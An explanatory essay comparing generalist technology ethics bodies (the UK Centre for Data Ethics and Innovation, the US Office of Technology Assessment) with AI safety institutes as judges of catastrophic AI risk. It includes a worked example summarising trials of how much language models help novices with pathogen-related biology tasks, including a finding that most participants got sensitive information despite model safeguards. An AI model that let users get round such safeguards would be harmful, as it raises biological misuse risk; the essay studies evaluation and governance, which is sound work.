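# Generalist technology ethics bodies and specialist AI safety institutes: which can judge catastrophic risk?

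## What are the two kinds of body, and what does judging a catastrophic AI risk require?

A generalist ethics body is a public body that advises a government on the ethics and governance of many technologies or many uses of data. Its members hear experts, consult the public and write reports. National bioethics commissions work this way, as did the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised ministers on data and artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US also announced its institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

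| | Generalist ethics body | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Many technologies or uses of data, and the ethical and social questions they raise | Frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) and their severe risks |
| Staff | Policy officials, with outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and medicine | Machine-learning researchers and engineers, with specialists in fields such as biology and cyber security |
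| Method | Expert panels, consultation, reviews of evidence | Tests on the models themselves, sometimes before release |
| Product | Reports and recommendations | Test results, testing tools, technical research |
| Power | Usually advice only | Usually advice only, with access to models by the developer's consent |

Either kind of body might have to advise on catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI leads to mass casualties, the collapse of critical systems or loss of human control over AI. To do that well, it needs technical competence, meaning the ability to estimate a risk itself from evidence, without relying on the developer's account.

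*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the standard description of the early institutes in the UK, the US and Japan. It found that all three were technical bodies inside government, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI policy, and had no regulatory powers. Evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, were central to their work. Araujo and colleagues thought the narrow remit and lack of powers kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. They also reported critics' complaints that the institutes were too specialised, risked duplicating existing bodies, and were too close to the companies whose models they tested.

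As of October 2024, the AI safety institutes described as "technical" varied widely. The UK institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development. Only the UK institute had published much on actual evaluations.

The lack of powers was deliberate. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would not designate any AI system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its staff would find out what a model could do and leave others to decide whether that was acceptable.

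### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Judging a risk can mean estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (risk estimation), or deciding whether people should bear that risk (risk acceptance). American regulators argued for a long time over the difference, starting with chemicals. After disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress ordered a study of how federal agencies assessed such hazards. The National Research Council published the study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

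The committee behind it defined risk assessment as using the facts to establish what exposure to a hazard does to people's health. Risk management was the business of weighing the options and choosing one, with economic, social and political concerns in the balance. A full assessment had four steps:

1. Find out whether the substance causes the harm at all.
2. Work out how the probability of harm changes with the dose.
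3. Estimate how much exposure people get.
4. Combine these into a description of the risk, including its uncertainties.

The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management clearly separate in their reasoning, but it did not want to put them in separate organisations. It saw no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, and it expected a separate assessment body to be less responsive to regulators' needs. It thought the underlying problem was sparse data, which moving the assessors to another organisation would not fix.

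That finding counts against the hope that reorganising agencies will produce knowledge. But the comparison with AI is limited, because the agencies of 1983 already had assessors and the proposal was to relocate them. In 2023, according to the UK government, most evaluations of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. An institute that ran its own tests would therefore add data.

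The National Research Council committee also conceded that values affect the estimate. Where data are missing, assessors have to choose an inference, such as which mathematical model to use to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and science does not fully settle that choice. The committee recommended that agencies write down which inference they chose and why.

In 1996 another committee concluded, in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, that the 1983 scheme was still too simple. The report describes many cases in which extensive analysis persuaded few of the people who needed persuading. The US government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material might leak from a proposed waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Many technical experts came to think the site potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans did not. Part of their objection was that Nevada had no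 nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site. Better estimates of leakage could not resolve that objection. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials ran test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but the controversy grew. Some neighbours suspected that by the time the results came in, too much money would have been spent on the plant for the government to refuse it. People could have the same suspicion about tests of a finished AI model shortly before its launch.

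The committee concluded that officials need to get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning answers to the questions that the affected people are asking. It therefore wanted experts, officials and affected groups to deliberate together from the start, when they decide what to analyse. This conflicts with a division of labour in which technical specialists finish their analysis and then hand it to ethicists.

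It did not claim that every risk needs a public debate. Few airline passengers understand aircraft engineering, but they mostly trust the institutions that do. Problems arise when people disagree about the state of the science, about fairness and consent, or about basic goals. Catastrophic AI risk plausibly involves all of these disagreements.

Estimating the risk requires measurement because opinions, however varied, can't establish how often a novice succeeds with a model's help. Deciding whether to accept the risk requires legitimacy because most of the people who would be harmed had no say in creating it, and because no experiment can determine how much additional risk of an epidemic is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now treats acceptance as a separate step. Developers who sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable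 risk, determining whether their model meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. The first decision about acceptance is therefore made by the company, which has the most to gain from proceeding.

### A worked example: the novice and the pathogen

What does a minister need to know when officials warn that a model due for release next month may help a novice make a dangerous pathogen?

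Part of the risk can be measured as uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

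This result does not rule out uplift. There were so few successes that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group's rate held at 6.6%, that range is compatible with a rate of about 1.6% to about 17% for the AI group. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, again with a range that included no improvement.

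*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used models of roughly the same generation and tested 57 novices on biology problems they could solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat the experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores.

Hong's trial would reassure a minister who read nothing else, while Zhang's study would probably alarm one. The two findings are compatible because keeping cells alive and answering questions are different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Judging the risk also requires knowing which of those steps stops a would-be attacker, and that takes people who understand both the biology and the models.

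The minister will probably also have a study by the developer, such as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's developers compared an unreleased version of their model with Kimi K3, an existing model, to see which gave a novice more help in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. An expert scored the written plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The developers acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant and covers only one pathogen. Comparing a new model with an existing one shows only the risk that the new model adds, so a series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last, could all pass such a test while the total risk climbed. A body with technical competence could rerun the trial against a different baseline, while a body without it could only read the report and ask questions.

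Measurements also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of Hong's trial and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Bad advice was therefore part of what held the novices back, and that obstacle shrinks as models improve. The trial was the largest public one of its kind, but it was a poor guide to the latest models little more than a year after it ended.

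The rest of the estimate is inference. In simplified form:

extra expected harm = (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × H

Here N is the number of people who try, p is the chance that each of them succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success. The subscript 0 marks the world without the model and 1 the world with it. The trials provide evidence only about the two values of p, and only through stand-in tasks. Estimating N is a job for intelligence services, and the model may change N because people who would not otherwise have tried might do so. H depends on the pathogen and on the public health response.

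Even the values of p depend on several uncertain assumptions. Hong's participants were mostly undergraduates, and a determined attacker may be more persistent. The models in that trial ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), which a released product would normally have. But 89.6% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. Models working alone also often outscored the novices who used them, so people may get more out of the same systems with practice.

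Specialists disagree about these leaps. Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. But more than nine in ten of Hong's novices failed with or without AI, which suggests that inexperience is a substantial barrier, at least for eight weeks' work with 2025 models.

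*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes judging uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks against a preset threshold. In its trial with 527 red teams (groups playing the attacker), uplift was below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological tasks. A trial can show whether a model exceeds the threshold, but the minister has to decide where to set it, based on how much extra risk people should bear and for what benefit. The minister also has to decide who carries the burden of proof when the evidence is compatible with both a fall in risk and a large rise, and whether to press the developer for a delay, stronger safeguards or restricted access.

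### Six tests for any such body

The example suggests what to look for in a body that claims to judge catastrophic risk, whether its members are philosophers or engineers.

1. Skilled staff. Could its people run the pathogen study, or at least find the flaws in someone else's? Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, point out that institutes on public money compete for such people with generously funded AI companies.
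2. Access to models or data. Sending questions to a finished model through the developer's interface reveals less than examining its inner workings, or the version that existed before the final rounds of training. It also matters whether the access is voluntary, so that the developer can withdraw it, or rests on law, as it does for the EU's AI Office.
3. Tools and computing power. Large-scale testing needs software and hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran part of their study on Inspect, a free testing framework that the UK institute built.
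4. Freedom to publish. Can staff report an unwelcome result if a minister or a developer would prefer silence? The National Academies committee considered it critical to protect analysis from political pressure.
5. Legal security. A body has statutory footing if an act of parliament sets out its existence, independence and powers, so that a minister cannot end them by decision alone. The UK government promised its institute funding for the rest of the decade, but only if the institute could show a continuing need for it.
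6. Effect on decisions. Good science can go nowhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent $6 million reassessing the dangers of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and the National Academies committee doubted that even an agreed answer would do much for the decisions at hand, such as where to put waste incinerators.

Staff, access and tools make a body competent to judge catastrophic AI risk. Freedom to publish, legal security and influence affect whether it stays competent and whether anyone uses its judgments.

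A body can have all of this in its first year and lose it later. Researchers leave for better-paid jobs, a developer stops sharing models before release, or a new minister changes the remit. A body can also become less competent without losing any staff. A team still relying on the 2025 laboratory trial to advise ministers in November 2026 would have had the same people and credentials, but its estimate would have been out of date. Assessing a body therefore requires evidence of what it could do several generations of models after it opened, as well as what it could do at the start.

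## What did the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation do, and why did it end?

The UK government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in its 2017 Autumn Budget and consulted the public on its remit in 2018. The Centre was to cover the whole economy and point out missed opportunities as well as harms. Ministers planned to give it a statutory footing but never did. They moved it inside a department, closed its board, renamed it and then, in January 2025, divided its staff among other teams.

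### An adviser without powers

The original plan is clearest in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), the transcript of a February 2019 hearing with the Centre's first chair, Roger Taylor. The Centre had £2.5 million for the next 12 months, out of about £9 million over three years, and Taylor worked two or three days a week. The minister in charge had to respond to the Centre's recommendations but did not have to accept them. When an MP asked what powers he would have if another department refused to cooperate, Taylor said he could only report the refusal.

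Taylor said the lack of a statute would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway and could only give advice. He agreed that the law should secure an advisory body's independence, and he hoped the government would turn to this early in 2020, but he wanted to test the model first. The legislation would then settle the Centre's powers and size, and whether it should report to a minister or to Parliament.

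Darren Jones, an MP on the committee, had already tried and failed to write the Centre into the Data Protection Bill. He asked Taylor what would keep the Centre relevant if the political leadership changed. Taylor replied that it would be inappropriate to press for stronger powers until the Centre had shown that it worked. This was reasonable for the chair of a new body with friendly ministers, but it left the Centre dependent on their successors. A statute would have made the board much harder to close, even if Taylor may have been right that it would not have changed the board's advice.

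He also told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the Centre would look for harms and missed opportunities in the short to medium term and recommend immediate actions. It would not focus on very long-term issues. That ruled out most of what people meant by catastrophic AI risk in 2019.

### The reviews and what came of them

Between 2018 and 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation grew from 3 staff to 46, according to its *Two year review* (2021). Its annual budget reached £4.5 million, and it published 12 reports.

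The government commissioned the Centre's two largest reviews. The review of online targeting, published in February 2020, covered the use of personal data to decide which adverts, posts and videos each person sees. It recommended that the planned regulator for online harms oversee these systems, with powers to demand information and audit algorithms. It also recommended requiring platforms to keep public archives of political adverts and give independent researchers secure access to data on questions of public importance. The Centre also wanted the regulators for communications, data protection and competition to coordinate their work.

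Much of this happened in some form. The three regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation judged that the government's draft Online Safety Bill had adopted "the spirit" of its recommendations. The government was more cautious about access for researchers. The Centre had wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to have the power to give them access to platforms' data, whereas the draft bill required Ofcom to investigate how access might improve. It is hard to tell how much the review itself achieved, because the government had proposed an online harms regulator before the review appeared, and the claim of influence is the Centre's own.

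The second review, published in November 2020, examined bias in algorithms used in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. It argued that an organisation remains responsible for a decision even if an algorithm makes it. It advised the government to help existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors rather than create a single AI regulator, and called for more openness about the algorithms that public bodies use to make significant decisions about people.

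That last recommendation contributed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. The Centre worked on the standard with the Central Digital and Data Office, the government's digital policy team. The two bodies first hired the research firm BritainThinks to find out what the public would want to know about such tools.

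Central government was slow to use the standard, and the Centre could not require anyone to adopt it. In September 2023 a former member of the Centre's advisory board complained about the slow uptake in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, and was disappointed that the government's white paper on AI had not promoted the standard. In February 2024 the government said it would require departments to use the standard.

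In December 2021, the Centre also published a roadmap for AI assurance, meaning checks that allow outsiders to trust a system, much as an audit allows investors to trust a company's accounts. It had found a fragmented field with no consensus on how to decide whether an AI system was fair or safe. The Centre did not plan to do the testing itself, but wanted Britain to build an industry of firms that would test systems against agreed standards.

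Meanwhile, the Centre was doing more practical work for public bodies. It advised on the NHS contact-tracing app during the pandemic, helped Police Scotland design oversight for its use of data, and supported the Ministry of Defence in drafting ethical principles for AI. This work probably made the Centre more useful to the government day to day. It also made it look less like an independent adviser and more like the team of civil servants it later became.

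### How the AI Barometer measured risk

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's broadest attempt to judge the risks of AI was its *AI Barometer Report* (June 2020), which covers five sectors: criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. More than 120 experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and government took part, according to the Centre's *An overview of the CDEI's AI Barometer* (2020), although the report itself gives the number as "over 100".

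The method had five steps:

1. Staff read the policy and research literature, interviewed experts, and listed about 25 risks and 10 opportunities for each sector.
2. They cut each risk down to a sentence or two. One of the criminal justice risks was that people would game the algorithms that score offenders by manipulating the data fed into them.
3. Each panel took two online surveys. Every question showed two risks and asked which was more likely to occur in the next three years or, in the other survey, which would have more impact.
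4. Software turned these choices into scores for likelihood and impact, on a scale from 0 to 100.
5. Staff multiplied the two scores together to rank the risks. They then held a half-day workshop for each sector, where 20 to 30 people discussed the results and looked closely at three of the highest-scoring risks.

Asking for comparisons makes sense because people are better at saying which of two things is worse than at putting a number on either, and the software can combine many such choices into one ranking. The panels made more than 4,700 comparisons over ten surveys. With 17 to 20 people scoring each sector, each person made roughly 25 per survey, out of about 300 possible pairs. The answers were fairly consistent with one another, with an average reliability of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure measures only agreement, and experts who agree can all be wrong. The Centre for Data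 Ethics and Innovation warned that the scores recorded perceptions of risk, not actual levels of risk.

A bigger problem for catastrophic risk is what the scores leave out. Statistical models for this kind of data commonly assume that

P(A chosen over B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of risks A and B. Only the gap between the scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. As the report explains, a likelihood score of 0 marks the risk that panellists most consistently ranked as least likely. It does not mean that the risk has no chance of happening. Similarly, a score of 100 for impact goes to the risk that they most consistently ranked as worst. If everyone agrees on which risk is worst, it scores 100 whether it is slightly worse than the next one or a million times worse.

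Multiplying the two scores can rank risks in the opposite order to their expected harm, even though it resembles the usual calculation of probability times severity. Suppose a biased lending algorithm has a 90% chance of harming 10,000 people, and an attack on the power grid has a 1% chance of harming 10 million people equally badly. The expected number of victims is 9,000 for the algorithm and 100,000 for the attack. A panel might reasonably give the algorithm 90 for likelihood and 60 for impact, and the attack 10 and 100. The products are 5,400 and 1,000, so the algorithm comes out more than five times as serious, although its expected harm is about one-eleventh as large.

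Something like this happened in the finance results. One risk was that automated trading would link markets and institutions in new ways, so that trouble at a single company could spread through the system. The panel placed it among the five risks with the greatest impact, but it scored low on likelihood and dropped out of the combined top five. The chapter goes on to discuss bias, cyberattacks and the concentration of data in detail. The Barometer did chart unlikely but high-impact risks separately, and its criminal justice chapter said that they needed contingency planning. Still, the ranking drew attention away from such risks, which include catastrophic ones.

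### What the Barometer left out

The 2020 report runs to about 150 pages. This is what it contains on the subjects that now dominate discussion of extreme AI risk:

| Subject | Treatment in the 2020 AI Barometer |
|---|---|
| Large language models | No mention. Chatbots appear as tools for customer service and for legal or health advice |
| AI with general, human-level abilities | No mention. The report calls AI "general-purpose" only in the sense that many industries can use it |
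| Loss of human control | Only as people trusting a particular tool too much or supervising it too little |
| Mass casualties | No mention of weapons or engineered pathogens. Protein modelling and drug discovery appear as benefits. The nearest risk is false claims about vaccines leading to outbreaks of disease |
| Collapse of critical systems | Some coverage: cyberattacks on energy infrastructure, flash crashes, and failures spreading through financial markets |

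The Barometer has a category called "AI Safety". Its examples are unsafe self-driving cars, flash crashes, facial recognition that fails in poor light, and more damaging cyberattacks. The energy panel placed cyberattacks among its five highest-impact risks, and the description of that risk mentions damage to critical national infrastructure. So the Barometer touched on one part of catastrophic risk as defined here, but it did not estimate how likely such an attack was or how many people it might harm.

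The timing is a strong defence against the charge that the Centre should have seen more. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the language model that made many researchers take the technology seriously, only about three weeks before the Barometer came out, and the research for the Barometer dated from before the pandemic. The Barometer's three-year horizon therefore ended around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022. A forecast of what would matter by then could leave out language models without being badly wrong.

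The method would probably have missed extreme risks anyway. Staff started from the existing policy literature, so a danger that few policy people had written about was unlikely to make the list. Panellists could raise new risks in the workshops, but the scoring was over by then. The health chapter considered only technology already in use at scale. When panellists thought two risks were equally likely, they were instructed to pick the one whose impact would come sooner. These rules were sensible for deciding what regulators should do next year, but each made it harder to identify a danger that was new and had not yet happened.

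The Centre did have contact with people worried about advanced AI. The report's acknowledgements include Ian Hogarth, the investor who in 2023 warned of a race to "God-like AI" and went on to lead the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Whatever he told the Centre in 2020, the report does not discuss the subject.

The Barometer was better at the job it was designed for. It drew attention to little-known problems, such as how far social care lagged behind health care in collecting and using data. It also treated the failure to use AI as a risk. The energy panel ranked the loss of public benefits from underuse among its most serious risks, because better use of data could help cut carbon emissions. A body that tests only for dangerous capabilities would probably miss the risk of underuse.

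Even so, some of the Barometer's rankings depended heavily on the technology at the time. The criminal justice panel put bad legal advice from chatbots among the less likely and less harmful risks. That may have been fair for the chatbots of 2020, but the panellists were judging a description of a tool, which did not change as the tools improved. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation planned to update the Barometer by adding sectors and consulting more people, but more opinions would not have shown what the newest models could do. It also planned a "Futures function" for longer-term issues.

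### Whom it could consult and what it could test

The Centre's board included people who understood machine learning as well as ethicists. Among its first members were Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Kriti Sharma, who worked on AI at the software company Sage. They served with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, former regulators, a bishop and the fertility doctor Robert Winston. By 2022 the board included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The Centre's last interim chair was Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher and Cambridge professor.

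The staff could also handle technical material. The Barometer explains how an attacker might change a trading algorithm's predictions by slightly altering the data it receives, and it cites research suggesting that one such attack can work against many different systems. But reading research on attacks is very different from attacking a model to test whether it can withstand them.

The Centre did little or none of that, as Taylor acknowledged in 2019. Asked whether money was holding the Centre back, he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it could not audit the algorithms of banks or police forces for bias on its own. The Centre relied on those organisations to work with it and try out different approaches. He looked to the Alan Turing Institute for expertise in auditing techniques. He also said that a regulator with an AI problem could not ring the Centre and have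 it send in a "hit team".

The other obstacle was access to the systems and their documents. At the same hearing, Darren Jones described an ethics review of one police force's predictive software that could conclude very little because the documents supplied to the reviewers were heavily redacted on grounds of commercial secrecy. Taylor agreed that the Centre would need to work with regulators that could demand the full documents. It was already working informally with the data protection and financial regulators. The Barometer's panellists met the same difficulty with facial recognition, because some of the firms supplying the police did not let outsiders test their products for bias. The Centre later recommended that the online regulator have powers to audit algorithms, which the Centre itself had never had.

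If a minister had asked the Centre about the novice and the pathogen in 2022, its board members could probably have found weaknesses in a developer's study, and its public engagement team could have organised a good discussion of how much risk people would accept. No one there had the means to repeat the experiment. Clark could have explained a great deal about frontier models, but he worked for a company that builds them, so his advice could not have replaced an independent estimate.

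Lack of money only partly explains why the Centre did not test models. The US institute counted as a technical body with only about a dozen staff, while the Centre had 46 in 2021, on roughly half the American budget. It could have hired a few engineers to test models, but it would still have needed developers to give them access. It spent its money on policy, public engagement and advice to other organisations because ministers had given it that job.

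### Why it ended

The Centre ended in stages. In 2023 ministers brought it fully inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Around August that year, officials told the Centre's advisory board that the board would be wound up. The board closed on 9 September without a public announcement, and the government updated its web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. In February 2024 the Centre dropped "ethics" from its name and became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

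The Centre ended in January 2025. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the people working on responsible AI in the public sector, including the transparency standard, moved to an enlarged Government Digital Service. The assurance team joined the new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team that studied public attitudes joined a team working on digital inclusion. The stated aim was to put specialists closer to the people adopting the technology. Much of the expertise stayed in government, but no single body still had the job of considering all these areas together.

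The department said it closed the board because members had fixed terms and it now wanted to draw on a wider range of experts. This explanation is hard to take at face value. Fixed terms do not explain why the department did not replace the members whose terms ended. And 16 months after giving up a formal board, the department announced that the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel.

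People who had worked with the Centre gave The Record a different account. A former senior official said that by the time of its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government was no longer clear what the Centre was for, and that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The official said the Office for AI, the government's AI policy team, was also struggling to get attention, and its white papers were repeatedly delayed. This suggests a wider loss of interest in AI policy before ChatGPT rather than a judgement on the Centre's work. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from two anonymous insiders with reason to be disappointed, though the dates are consistent with their account.

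Because the Centre had no statutory basis, ministers could act quietly in 2023, without giving reasons in public, though this does not explain their motives. A statute would not have guaranteed the Centre's survival, since governments do abolish statutory bodies and can also cut off their money, but a minister would have had to explain the decision publicly. The official recalled that staff at the start assumed the Centre would get a statutory footing or some other arm's-length status, but that assumption lapsed as ministers came and went.

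The Centre's purpose was vague from the beginning. Taylor said in 2019 that it could help in so many places that it risked spreading itself too thinly. He did not yet know whether it should educate the public, compel the disclosure of information or support regulators directly, and he planned to answer these questions when Parliament came to legislate. Parliament never did, which left the Centre without legal protection and without the debate that would have forced the government to decide what it was for.

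Nobody has produced evidence that ministers closed the board to make way for the new Frontier AI Taskforce, although the timing is striking. The closure came less than two months before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, when the Taskforce had £100 million, more than 20 times the Centre's annual budget in 2021. Lawrence told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure, but he did not say what they were. The plan for a statute had stalled well before ChatGPT appeared, and the Centre's staff carried on for more than a year after the summit. The government eventually split them up to speed the adoption of AI in public services and the economy.

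The new priority more likely ended a body that was already weak. When ministers suddenly wanted to know whether AI models could help people build weapons, the Centre had five years' experience of AI policy but no way to find out. Ministers could have given it engineers and access to models, but they chose to start again with a new team. The Centre was in no position to object because it had no law or strong minister to protect it.

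## Have other generalist bodies assessed extreme risks competently?

A body with a broad remit can still have technical depth, although the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised on many technologies and tested none of them. The best example is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 on subjects from energy to health care. One of its studies estimated how many people a nuclear war would kill. Two European bodies that advised on AI between 2018 and 2020 relied on their members' existing knowledge, and neither produced a comparable estimate.

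### An office of analysts for Congress

Congress created OTA because its members were tired of relying on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often had to depend on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money if Congress approved a programme.

The office's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million by 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). From 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143, about three times the number at the UK Centre in 2021. OTA also hired many contractors, and its managers thought they could not do authoritative work on new fields without them. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

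Its governing board had six senators and six members of the House of Representatives, split equally between the parties. The director, whom the board appointed for up to six years, sat on it without a vote. A study went through these steps:

1. A committee chair asked for it, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board or the director could also start one.
2. OTA's analysts and contractors did the work, with advice from a panel of outsiders.
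3. Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft.
4. The director approved the report and the board authorised its release.
5. OTA sent it to the committee that had asked for it, and then published it.

OTA's outside panel had a smaller role than the panels behind the UK's AI Barometer, whose opinions formed its findings. In its nuclear war study, OTA thanked its advisers for their criticism, noted that they did not necessarily endorse the report, and took full responsibility for the contents. OTA estimated the risks but avoided recommending particular policies, leaving Congress to decide which risks to accept.

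By law, federal agencies had to give OTA information when it asked, and its board could issue subpoenas. But the same law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its analysts could check other people's measurements and recalculate from them but could not take their own.

### Estimating the deaths from a nuclear war

In the 1970s the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the Defense Department's estimates of casualties from a nuclear attack and concluded that some assumptions were unreasonable. The department then revised its figures, as Physics Today reported in 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to repeat the exercise for a wider range of attacks and for the weapons both sides had by then. The resulting report, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), examined four kinds of attack by each superpower on the other.

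| Attack | Deaths in the US | Deaths in the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| One city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 220,000 to 2.5 million, across the variants for both cities | See left |
| Oil refineries, using ten missiles | About 5 million | About 1 million |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Under 1% to 11% of the population | Under 1% to 5% of the population |
| Military and economic targets, using much of the arsenal | 70 million to 160 million | 20% to 40% of the population |

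The refinery attack shows how the method worked. The analysts imagined political leaders ordering as much damage to energy production as ten missiles could do, regardless of civilian deaths. They gave the Soviet side large SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, and the American side a mix of Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles with smaller warheads. They calculated that the Soviet attack would destroy 64% of American refining capacity, and the American attack 73% of Soviet capacity. They then estimated deaths from blast and fallout, using data on where people lived.

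Five times as many Americans as Soviets died in this scenario, even though the Soviet Union lost more of its refining capacity. This was because Soviet refineries tended to be farther from people's homes, and because the Soviet warheads were bigger and did more damage around their targets.

Next, the analysts tested how their assumptions affected the results. If the warheads exploded on the ground and Americans used the best fallout shelter within two miles of home, US deaths fell by a third. Nobody had data on the type of housing near Soviet refineries, so OTA estimated about 1.5 million deaths if people lived in houses and 800,000 if they lived in apartment blocks. Four years later, the National Research Council asked regulators to be just as open about their assumptions.

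The third case mattered most for policy, because some strategists hoped that a nuclear war confined to military targets could stay limited. The deaths would come mainly from fallout, and the estimates varied more than tenfold depending on the weather and how many people found shelter. OTA still concluded that even in the best imaginable case, such an attack would kill more than a million people in either country, and that uncertainty about the results might matter more than the attack's limited aims.

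OTA's independence was limited because, for the two largest kinds of attack, it relied on calculations by executive agencies, and Congress did not want to take the executive branch's word. Its staff surveyed these studies, including classified ones, and worked out why they disagreed. OTA declined to merge them into a best estimate because too many factors were uncertain. Outsiders could not easily check the figures. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) say that their work in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* allowed people outside the mostly classified government world to calculate such casualties for the first time.

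Even by the strict definition used here, I would count this as technical competence in the cases where OTA compared rival studies and could explain why they differed. The evidence of competence is weaker for the largest attack, because all the studies came from one side of the argument and might have contained the same mistake.

The office was also frank about what it could not estimate. Its first finding was that the effects nobody could calculate were "at least as important" as those it had tried to calculate. The death tolls covered only the first 30 days. After that, survivors would have to restart production before stocks of food and fuel ran out, and OTA could not predict whether they would succeed. It commissioned a short story about life after the war in Charlottesville, Virginia, to give legislators some sense of what its estimates left out.

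Some of the gaps were serious. OTA tried to describe a small bomb that terrorists might set off in a big city, but gave up because what was known about military weapons did not apply there. Its summary of long-term effects covers radiation and ozone damage but not smoke. In 1983 atmospheric scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet, an effect now called nuclear winter. OTA had at least repeated an earlier National Academy of Sciences warning that nobody could rule out serious ecological damage.

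### Why Congress closed it

Critics complained for years that OTA was slow, expensive and biased, and that it duplicated other agencies' work. Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that handled its budget, said as early as 1979 that colleagues' questions made him doubt the need for it. Some critics also said that it neglected public input and was inconsistent in spotting ethical and social issues, two areas where the UK Centre was strong.

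In 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress, legislators defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* attributes this to a political pledge to reduce the number of congressional staff. OTA was a convenient target because closing it let Congress eliminate one of its own agencies before cutting anyone else's.

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* links experts' strategies to the structure of the institution they serve, and compares OTA with the congressional agencies that survived. OTA served both parties and many committees, so openly taking sides would have been dangerous. Neutrality made its work more credible, but probably also meant that few legislators needed the office enough to fight for it.

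Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law, with a board, a director's post and powers, but it has had no funding since February 1996. Creating a body by statute therefore does not protect it from people who control its budget. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget did not include the money.

Congress was slow to rebuild this expertise. In 2002 it asked its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, to start assessing technologies, and the agency had completed 16 assessments by 2019. That year the agency opened a science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140.

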